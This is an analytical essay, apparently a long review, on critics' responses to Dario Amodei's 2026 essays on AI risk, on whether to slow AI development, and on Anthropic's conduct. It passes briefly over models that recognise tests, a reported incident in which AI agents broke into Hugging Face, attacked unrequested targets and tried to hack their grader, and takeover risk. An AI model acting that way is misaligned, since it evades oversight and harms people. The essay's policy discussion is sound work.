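The essay also conflicts with what Anthropic wrote in 2023 about how much warning to expect. Anthropic said then that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI existed. If so, legislators who wait for clear evidence may not get it in time. The problem is worse if models can recognise tests, as Amodei himself warns. He wants governments to learn from the results that companies disclose, but those results will be reassuring if a dangerous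 model behaves well in tests.

### When waiting for evidence makes sense

Suppose a rule costs C and reduces the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of L. The rule is worth its cost when Δp × L is greater than C.

In a footnote, Amodei puts the value of all labour in the economy at $60 trillion a year. If we count only 20 years of that labour as the loss from human extinction, the loss would be $1,200 trillion. This is far too low, because it leaves out the value of the people themselves. Even so, a rule costing $1.2 trillion would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Cost alone is therefore rarely a good reason to reject an effective rule.

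Amodei's better argument is that Δp may be zero or even negative. He worries that overly prescriptive laws will make companies waste time on tests that don't improve safety. In his June 2026 post, he explained that Anthropic started with transparency because it had seen a high risk that laws written too early would create pointless compliance work and miss the most important dangers.

Waiting can therefore produce a better rule if the evidence comes soon enough. Suppose legislators could pass a crude rule today that reduces the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, or wait for evidence and pass a precise rule that reduces it by three. If the burden of either rule is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe, waiting is better only if the precise rule has more than a one-in-three chance of being passed in time.

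Suppose also that convincing evidence is equally likely to appear at any time in the next five years, and that legislators need a year to act on it. If the danger is four years away, there is a 60% chance that the evidence will appear within three years, in time to act, so it is better to wait. If the danger is two years away, the evidence has to appear within one year. The chance of that is only 20%, so it is better to pass the crude rule now.

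The figures are made up, but a shorter timeline weakens the case for waiting under any similar assumptions, and Amodei's timeline is unusually short. He notes that many of the social consequences may come a few years after the technology. That delay would give governments more time to deal with unemployment, but it is less reassuring about AI systems that might try to take over as soon as they could.

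Events in 2026 partly tested Amodei's approach. By June, he had concluded that the risks were "clearly here" and wanted binding rules. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by September he was calling for an immediate slowdown and warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Evidence that satisfied him did arrive before powerful AI, which supports his approach. But if his September warning was right, legislators had very little time left to act. His critics still weren't satisfied. The headline of Olson's (2026) column, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, repeated their January charge.

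### Backlash and what is politically possible

Governments could also pass a crude rule now and replace it with a precise one later. Amodei's main objection is that, although it is easy to say no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, "in practice this attitude simply leads to backlash". A bad law could make all safety legislation look silly and stop a better one from passing.

How much this matters also depends on the timeline. In the example above, if the danger is four years away, waiting reduces the probability of catastrophe by an average of 1.8 percentage points (60% of three). Passing the crude rule first and replacing it if evidence arrives reduces it by 2.2 points, unless the first rule makes the second harder to pass. If backlash cuts the chance of getting the precise rule from 60% to below 40%, waiting is better. If the danger is only two years away, waiting reduces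 the probability by 0.6 points. The crude rule alone reduces it by one point, so passing that rule is better even if backlash rules out any improvement.

The critics doubted that backlash was as likely as Amodei thought. Shapira said that when he suggested to ordinary people that AI might go rogue and kill everyone, about three quarters nodded along. Stewart pointed out that Amodei contributes to the backlash by describing worried people as quasi-religious. Amodei notes that the public seems much more concerned than policymakers, and says this gives him hope for a consensus. The opposition he expects must therefore come largely from officials and the industry.

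The response to Hubinger's post in September showed how people can react when an AI company's employee speaks plainly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Many commentators treated the post as either a blunder or marketing, but Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for other senators on AI's dangers. The article suggested that researchers often use a 10% probability to express uncertainty about a new technology, while most people hear it as they would a warning that one in ten planes will crash.

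The widespread surprise suggests that earlier warnings, including Amodei's 25% figure, hadn't reached many people. Similar language in January still might not have had the same effect, because the models were more capable by September and a resignation attracts attention that a chief executive's essay doesn't.

Greenblatt asked Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do from what he thinks is achievable with limited political will. He guessed that, with enough political support to avoid a backlash, Amodei would favor very strong action without further evidence of risk, though perhaps only once AI was capable enough. He also distinguished the evidence a reasonable government would need from the evidence that would persuade a reluctant one.

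This is a fair request, because Amodei combines the two kinds of reason. He says sceptics may be right and regulation often backfires, which would be reasons for caution under any government. He also says people should be "pragmatic" about the opposition they expect, which is a judgement about politics. A senator who reads the essay can't tell whether Amodei thinks stronger rules would be wrong or only unpopular. If Amodei thinks they would only be unpopular, he might have made them less so by saying he considered them justified.

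### Judging a company by its average statement

In a later exchange in 2026, Bensinger suggested judging Anthropic by whether its average statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it, adequately informs people who know nothing about the danger. By this standard, a few alarming quotations that someone already worried about AI could find by searching wouldn't be enough.

Bensinger thought Anthropic failed this test. He noted that Amodei had given his 25% figure only because someone asked him on stage, and that few people outside the field would know what "really, really badly" meant. Anthropic had no urgent warning on its home page. Bensinger also quoted Amodei telling lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to address through policy, and found this unjustifiable from someone who expected powerful AI so soon. He thought the scariest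 paragraphs of the essay were more candid than Anthropic's usual statements, and that Greenblatt's response was more candid than the essay.

The test keeps both sides from relying on isolated quotations, but nobody has carried it out systematically. The result would depend heavily on how the statements were weighted. A software company publishes many product announcements, and these would lower its average even if it also issued frequent and prominent warnings. Bensinger's underlying question, whether someone who follows the company's public statements would understand the danger, is easier to answer fairly, and a survey of Anthropic's customers could answer it.

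By either measure the essay probably improved Anthropic's record, because Amodei promoted it widely and it was far more alarming than a typical company announcement. Several critics were glad he had written it. Greenblatt agreed with its core message and appreciated that Amodei stated his views publicly and relatively clearly. He also admired the demand for limits on how democratic governments use AI, which he thought might hurt Anthropic politically. Mowshowitz called the essay "a mild positive update on Anthropic" and contrasted it with the writings of Sam Altman, which he said were about cool ideas and raising revenue.

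Stewart told Shapira that he was pleased Amodei had engaged with the subject, though he thought AI executives had set a low bar. He expected most readers to remember only the broadest message, that AI is becoming extremely powerful and could be very dangerous, and he agreed with that message. He thought it could be a little risky to persuade people that AI is becoming powerful without also persuading them that it could be dangerous, but he believed the public needed to understand both.

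## Whether slowing AI development is possible

Many of the critics who found Amodei too calm wanted governments to slow AI development, or to stop it until somebody knows how to control the result. In January he ruled out both. His reasons take up two paragraphs near the end of the essay and come down to four premises:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computing power.
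2. If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, the autocracies would carry on.
4. Nobody could persuade the autocracies to stop, because AI is worth so much and there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

He concludes that the most anyone can hope for is a "slight moderation", made possible by the few years' lead that export controls would give the democracies. In a footnote he explains that the lead couldn't last longer because China would eventually make its own chips.

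In a discussion with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at the World Economic Forum in Davos the week before the essay came out, Amodei conceded that he would like to slow down. He said he couldn't because of the race against China. One reader of the essay saw this as motivated reasoning. Amodei's explanation still narrows the dispute, because it means his main objection to slowing down was that others wouldn't do the same.

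### Pessimism about agreements

Another reader accepted Amodei's rejection of doomerism about misalignment but asked why he was a doomer about a slowdown. The reader thought that predicting whether countries could agree on and enforce one was about as hard as predicting whether developers could avoid misalignment. Amodei's forecast of what China would do also relies on reasoning from high-level incentives, which he distrusts when others apply it to AI systems.

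The forecast could also help make itself true, as Bensinger complained. If each government expects the other to race, both will race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

Amodei has more evidence on his side than this comparison suggests. Nobody has seen a superhuman AI system choose its goals, but governments have competed for weapons many times. One reader called for "a Baruch plan for AGI", referring to the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan and tested a bomb in 1949. Treaties eventually limited nuclear weapons, but only after the United States and the Soviet Union had each built thousands.

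A better objection came from a reader who agreed that stopping would be very difficult, but pointed out that surviving without stopping might be very difficult too, and that the essay offers no evidence about which is harder. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 40%, as Greenblatt estimates, and a treaty would halve it. An attempt with a one-in-ten chance of securing the treaty would then reduce the risk by two percentage points on average. That would justify a serious attempt unless the attempt itself did more harm, for example by giving China time to catch up during failed negotiations.

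Readers also asked what would change Amodei's mind. One asked how a "warning shot", meaning an incident that clearly showed the danger without causing a disaster, would affect the prospects for a slowdown. Amodei doesn't consider this possibility in the essay.

### Checking that the other side has slowed down

Greenblatt rejected the fourth premise outright. He thought the United States and China could verify and enforce a deal in which both slowed down. He considered the best deals feasible, though substantially harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties, and thought some useful deals would be very easy to enforce. For example, each side could destroy a large fraction of its computing power to slow later progress. He didn't expect governments to find the political will, but he thought a reasonable American government would pursue such a deal strongly.

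Amodei's first premise, that powerful AI comes from data and raw computation, gives this view some support. If it is true, anyone who wants to build powerful AI needs an enormous number of chips, which other countries can look for. One reader argued that a developer could split a training run between several sites but would still need at least as many chips, and that a country would find it harder to hide a chip industry than a training run. Amodei's plan also relies on this need for chips, since refusing to sell them to China can delay it only if they are scarce and hard to replace. Someone else replied that developers would find plenty of ways to disguise AI systems spread over many places, and doubted that a slowdown starting in January 2026 would stay stable for more than five to ten years.

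Researchers have proposed ways to organise the checking. Belfield's (2025) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests an international agency to monitor national rules, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would build on existing export controls, which Amodei wants to use to win a race but which could also become part of a treaty to limit one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that technical tools could allow both countries to hold back without naively trusting each other, as they did with nuclear weapons. But much of this is still at the planning stage. In its recommendations on automated AI research, the Washington think tank IFP says the US government should use its talks with China to "prepare verification measures".

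Inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose two governments each value winning the race at 1, and losing or an AI catastrophe at 0. If both race, there is a 25% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.375 to each. If both keep to a slowdown, the chance of catastrophe falls to 5% and they share the benefits equally, so the deal is worth 0.475 to each.

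Both governments prefer the deal to a race, but each would do even better by racing in secret without being caught. It would then win unless there was a catastrophe, which gives undetected cheating an expected value of 0.75. If the other side resumes racing whenever it detects cheating, inspectors need to catch about 73% of attempts to make cheating worse than keeping the deal.

That threshold depends on how dangerous the two governments think a race is. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, inspectors would have to catch about 94% of attempts to cheat. If they put it at 60%, neither would want to cheat even without inspections. Amodei treats the lack of enforcement as a fixed obstacle, but his essay was meant to make governments more worried, and the more worried they are, the less enforcement an agreement should need.

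### How much time a freeze would buy

One of the essay's readers estimated what would happen if the largest training runs stopped growing. Developers improve AI partly by using more computing power and partly by finding better algorithms, which get the same result with less computing power. If computing power grows by a factor of c each year and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a, then "effective compute" grows by a factor of c × a. A system that is T years away on this trend needs (c × a)^T times today's effective compute.

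With computing power frozen, algorithms have to supply the whole increase. If that takes T′ years, then a^T′ = (c × a)^T, which gives

T′ = T × (1 + ln c / ln a).

The reader used Epoch AI's estimates that computing power grows by a factor of four to five each year and that algorithms improve by a factor of about three. With c = 4.5 and a = 3, the multiplier is 2.37, so AI that was five years away would be nearly twelve years away. The same formula can include Greenblatt's suggestion. Destroying 90% of all computing power would add 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3), the time that algorithms need to make up a factor of ten.

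| Time until dangerous AI on the current trend | If computing power stops growing | If both sides also destroy 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 2 years | 4.7 years | 6.8 years |
| 5 years | 11.8 years | 13.9 years |
| 10 years | 23.7 years | 25.8 years |

Freezing the growth of computing power would therefore delay powerful AI much less if it is coming soon. If Amodei's shortest forecast is right, the delay would be less than three years, and destroying most of the existing chips would matter more than the freeze.

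The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, but the rate could be slower or faster. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a freeze that limited experiments too would cause a longer delay. The reader also doubted that the trend could continue indefinitely, because it would eventually let someone train GPT-3, a large model from 2020, in a few months on a single graphics chip. But AI is now speeding up the research. If algorithms improved at twice the old pace, a would be 9, and the freeze would stretch five years to only 8.4.

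Greenblatt thought this last problem would be worst when slowing down was most urgent. Once AI systems do all the research, he expected, they could make many years of ordinary progress in a single year. If they made ten years' progress in a year, better algorithms would take about two and a half months to make up for a tenfold cut in computing power, unless the cut also slowed the research.

### What a lead in chips is worth

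Amodei's plan to use a lead in chips to make AI safer has a similar weakness. Greenblatt agreed that it could allow a moderate slowdown. A country with five times its rival's computing power could use one-fifth of it to match the rival's work on making AI more capable and the rest to make AI safe. But if progress is extremely fast by then, even a large advantage in chips may amount to a lead of only a few months.

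Greenblatt also noticed that the essay leaves out computer security. He thinks AI companies protect their models so poorly that the most capable governments could easily steal them, and that fixing this would take a long time. China could then have the best American model without training it. It would still need chips to run millions of copies, so export controls would keep some value, but the United States couldn't count on being years ahead. He added that the United States could steal Chinese models too, and if each country can steal the other's, it isn't clear that either has to race to keep up.

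### The change of position in September

Amodei had begun to change his position by the summer. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed the letter, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Anthropic endorsed it.

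On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote in bold type that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

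He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, the democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

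| | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI substantially | "Fundamentally untenable" | Necessary, without halting training |
| Rival companies | Will build it nearly as fast | Should agree on common limits |
| Authoritarian governments | No way to convince them to stop | Worth trying to coordinate with |
| Chips for China | Don't sell them | Don't sell them, and stop smuggling and remote access |

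Amodei wrote that proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026 he considered the models a "gold mine" of insight and thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He didn't describe this change as a retraction.

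That is a reasonable answer to people who wanted a pause in 2023, but it doesn't explain what Amodei wrote in January 2026. He argued then that a slowdown was impossible, not that it would be useless. His reasons were the simple recipe and the enormous rewards, and neither had changed by September. Researchers can learn more from later models, but the freeze calculation shows that an early freeze gains more time. A slowdown that begins when AI is already speeding up its own development has to be much stricter to gain the same year or two.

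### Who agreed to slow down

The response from other companies counted against the second premise. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Sam Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks and promised to let in evaluators on the same terms. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

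An executive can agree in public without giving anything up, however, and critics doubted that the companies would restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares. In a newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he attacked Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them, but METR has no such power.

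This is a sound objection to the first step on its own. Evaluators could still tell the public and other companies whether a developer was keeping its promises, and any agreement would require such reporting, but somebody else would have to act on their findings. The US government could do so if it chose, and Parekh recalled that in June it had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days.

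Olson wanted Amodei to stop his company's most advanced research, especially on AI agents that can build their own successors. She thought outside evaluators would only postpone the problem. She cited as precedents the moratorium leading biologists called in 1974 on certain gene-splicing experiments, and the agreement by countries such as the United Arab Emirates not to enrich uranium. Neither case involved companies competing for a market worth trillions of dollars, so they don't rebut Amodei's argument about incentives. But Olson also questioned the incentives themselves, arguing that many businesses want small, cheap models and haven't yet worked out how to use the technology they have. She thought Anthropic could remain extremely valuable by helping them, even if it gave up the race to superintelligence. If she is right, restraint would cost the companies less than Amodei assumed in January.

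### Whether hostility makes China race harder

Greenblatt had objected in January that he thought Amodei was implying democracies should use overwhelming power from AI to undermine authoritarian countries' sovereignty, and shouldn't consider offering those countries a share in any deal. A government that expects this has reason to race to develop AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected to Amodei's use of the Chinese threat to explain why his company had to help the United States.

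Anthropic holds roughly the opposite view. In a 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, it described one future in which the United States tightened export controls and kept its advantage in computing power, and another in which it didn't and China caught up. Anthropic argued that democracies would be most likely to engage China successfully on safety in the first. A country that is behind may have more to gain from an agreement that holds everyone back, but it may also conclude that its rival wants to keep it behind permanently.

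The September essay was a small test of whether a slowdown is possible, because Amodei asked for both cooperation and tighter restrictions. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to datacenters abroad. China's commerce and foreign ministries condemned the essay, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). State media focused on his claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. An expert quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called such language "hostile" and "groundless". In the United States, Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary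 of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it.

These reactions support part of Greenblatt's objection. The restrictions gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the whole proposal, including its call for cooperation. But the reactions don't show that China sped up its research in response, and China would probably have opposed the chip controls no matter how politely Amodei had proposed them.

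The quarrel did not prevent all cooperation either. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his next essay. A hotline would not limit AI development, but it shows that the two governments could agree on something about AI safety while still fighting over chips.

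### Fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation for the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block the release or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which would supply the penalty Karpf had found missing.

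The most specific new idea was a waiting period. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the period substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the state of the art.

This allowed critics to calculate how much slower Amodei was willing to go. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for waiting periods assume that companies apply the waits the whole time AI is taking over its own development.

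| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

According to one model, Anthropic's decision to delay one large training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this effect.

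Amodei had said in September that he wanted an extra year or two. By Lifland's estimates, the waiting period he recommends would provide less than half a year, unless the agency extended it or other limits added more time. Lifland still considered the idea promising and thought the 14-day version was useful practice.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and offering to slow to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading the details, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumed, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the critical level of capability. With a 14-day wait for each, the total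 delay would be 12 weeks. Lifland's shorter delays are probably more realistic, because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits.

Lifland's larger disagreement was about China. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. His group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, the United States would test Amodei's third premise before relying on it.

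Amodei later relied less on competition with China as a reason not to slow down. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) discussed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argued that the United States had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agreed, but he considered Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so he saw little benefit in a race to match it.

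### Which premises failed

Events since January have most weakened the second premise, that rivals would build what one company held back. The leaders of the main Western developers said they were willing to slow down together, and Amodei now wants a law that would require them to. His January critics were right that he had dismissed a joint slowdown too quickly. They can't yet claim that it works, because by early December the companies had announced no common limit on the pace of AI development.

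The first premise still holds, and AI's growing ability to do research makes the recipe easier to follow. The evidence on the other two is thin. Nobody has tested whether China would agree to a mutual slowdown, or whether inspections would work on the scale such a deal would need. So neither Greenblatt's confidence that a treaty could be enforced nor Amodei's doubt has been proven.

Amodei could fairly say that he followed his own rule, since he wrote in January that stronger evidence of danger would justify stronger action. But he had applied that rule to regulation, and had argued that a slowdown was impossible because of the money and power at stake. The Hugging Face incident made more people afraid of AI without making it less valuable, and that fear was enough to get his competitors to agree with him in a day. His January argument left out the possibility that fear could change what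 people were willing to do.

Amodei remains doubtful that a slowdown will work between countries. In December, he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but questioned whether such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*.

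## Whether Anthropic's conduct matches the essay

Anthropic kept building more capable models during the months when Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, and on 19 November 2026 it began selling its shares to the public. The following week, in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, the journalist Matthew d'Ancona (2026) described the company's story as "hubris presenting itself as morality", in which brilliant but feckless young people had gained colossal power over the fate of humanity. He wrote that an admirer might credit Anthropic with defying the Pentagon, withholding a dangerous model and promising a fortune to charity, but he rejected the admirer's conclusion.

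Some critics accuse Anthropic of inconsistency because they think nobody who believes the essay should build the technology it describes. Others accept that a company worried about AI might still build it, but say Anthropic has broken the standards it set for itself.

### Building what it warns about

Anthropic has always answered that it is better to have a careful developer at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast everyone moved, and the cautious ones could no longer study safety. Anthropic can also point to the influence of its safety framework, which was the first of its kind when it was published in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks,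 and legislators in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

Critics reply that each attempt to create a more careful company adds another competitor and speeds up the race. Bensinger recalled that when MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, people said it was crucial to support the company because the head of DeepMind couldn't be trusted. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic for similar reasons. Bensinger also accused Anthropic of pursuing AI that improves itself, which he thought might shorten the time left to prepare by years.

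Anthropic had given some people the impression that it would avoid this. Ruben Bloom, who works on the online forum LessWrong, said that employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Whether Anthropic promised this is disputed. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the company must have known what people believed, and that some were making major life decisions based on that belief. By April 2026 he thought Claude was very clearly at the frontier.

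The disagreement depends on two effects that nobody can measure well. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 40% if a less careful company leads the field and 20% if Anthropic does, and that Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of leading. Its presence then lowers the risk by five percentage points. But it may also hurry its competitors and leave less time for safety research. If that adds more than five points, the world would be safer without Anthropic. Anthropic does more good the more likely it is to lead, but the main way it can improve its chances is by racing harder.

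Building AI is therefore poor evidence that Amodei doesn't believe his warnings. Amodei calls the trillions of dollars at stake a trap, and Quartz pointed out that he is helping to lead this gold rush. He could still be caught in the trap himself. The weaker part of his position is the assumption that rivals won't hold back, which he holds less firmly now than he did in January.

### SB 1047 and the laws Anthropic supported

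The charge of broken standards has to be tested case by case. Amodei says Anthropic supported and helped craft SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The company was more equivocal about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they amended it. The changes it wanted included narrowing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which became law a year later and kept the idea of published safety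 plans but left out liability for catastrophes.

Mowshowitz called Anthropic's record on AI legislation "decidedly mixed". He thought SB 1047 was already remarkably surgical, and that Anthropic had used the argument for surgical regulation against it. Because the company had been so reluctant about modest proposals, he feared it would resist whatever rules came after transparency requirements.

Anthropic's conduct here matches the essay. In both 2024 and January 2026, it preferred disclosure to rules written before the evidence was available. A company that cared only about avoiding regulation might have behaved similarly, but it would have had little reason to tell the governor that SB 1047 was probably worth having, so the episode is slight evidence of sincerity. It reflects less well on Amodei's judgement, because the law he outlined in November 2026 would let the government block the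 training of a dangerous model, which goes well beyond SB 1047. He can say that the evidence has changed since 2024, but critics can respond that California would by now have had almost two years of practice in enforcing a weaker law.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines". He was less absolute about fully autonomous weapons, because they might help defend a democracy. But he wanted safeguards before anyone used them, since a handful of people could otherwise command an army of drones without needing anyone else to obey.

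A dispute with the US Defense Department tested whether Anthropic would hold to these lines. By d'Ancona's account, it began in autumn 2025, when Pete Hegseth demanded that the military be free to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of US citizens, which put a $200 million deal at risk. A promise to stay within the law wouldn't prevent what Amodei fears if, as in his own example, the government can legally record every conversation held in public and have AI sort the speakers by loyalty.

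In February 2026, after Amodei again refused to give way, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE company", and OpenAI took the business Anthropic had turned down. At the end of April, Hegseth told a Senate committee that Amodei was "an ideological lunatic".

The deal was worth about 14% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2025. The label could have cost Anthropic more than the deal, because other companies that sell to the military might have had to stop using Claude too. The quarrel also helped Anthropic. Claude rose to first place in the app rankings as annoyed customers cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions, and d'Ancona thought the row "worked wonders" for the company's image. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on this publicity when it refused. The loss it could expect at the time makes the refusal evidence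 about its motives, even though a cynic could call it a publicity stunt.

The quarrel began before the essay appeared, so Amodei may have chosen limits that matched Anthropic's existing position. He still held to them after publication, when the penalty was no longer hypothetical. Of the cases here, this is the best evidence that he means what he writes about governments abusing AI. Mowshowitz, who was scathing about the company's other commitments, gave it credit for this one. He had more hope for a stand that a company takes now than for a promise to take one later.

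Some readers objected instead that Anthropic shouldn't be arming the US government at all. One doubted that an American president would be any less prone to abuse such power than China's leader. Amodei argues that democracies need these tools to resist autocracies. He compares the tools to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

On 24 February 2026, in the same month as the Pentagon's penalty, Anthropic gave up the best-known limit on its behaviour. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most people took this to mean it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". A later version widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower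 its safeguards if a competitor was passing a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing development | Implied whenever safeguards fell short | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Stopping hostile states from stealing models | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
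| Existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons | Required | Still required |
| Future safety work | Safeguards that each new level of capability would trigger | A public "roadmap" of goals that aren't binding |
| Reporting | Mostly tied to particular models and thresholds | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some unreleased models |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the danger, in which case Anthropic must match their standard. Neither promise covers a close race against one careless rival, the situation Amodei worries about most.

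The promises may matter soon, because Anthropic appears to be near its own threshold for "highly capable" AI. That threshold is roughly the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though METR may have used a different baseline. But OpenAI is close behind, so Anthropic could reasonably say that it doesn't have the kind of lead that would oblige it to wait.

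Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the rewrite, which he led and had been pushing for since February 2025. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he said their purpose was never to get one company to stop alone. He thought the old version had started to require the impossible. At the next levels of capability, which Anthropic's leaders thought they might well reach within two years, Anthropic would have had to protect its models from government-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without halting development, perhaps for years, and he expected some competitors to treat a halt as an opportunity.

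Karnofsky also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop, so it was under enormous pressure to find that the model hadn't. He didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable decision as a result, but he had felt the pressure himself.

Karnofsky's remaining argument was that a pause might not alarm anybody. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping someone to build a biological weapon was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", and thinks one that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm. That is a good reason not to promise a pause in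 advance, but it is awkward for Amodei, who wants stronger laws to wait for the kind of evidence Karnofsky expects companies to lack.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

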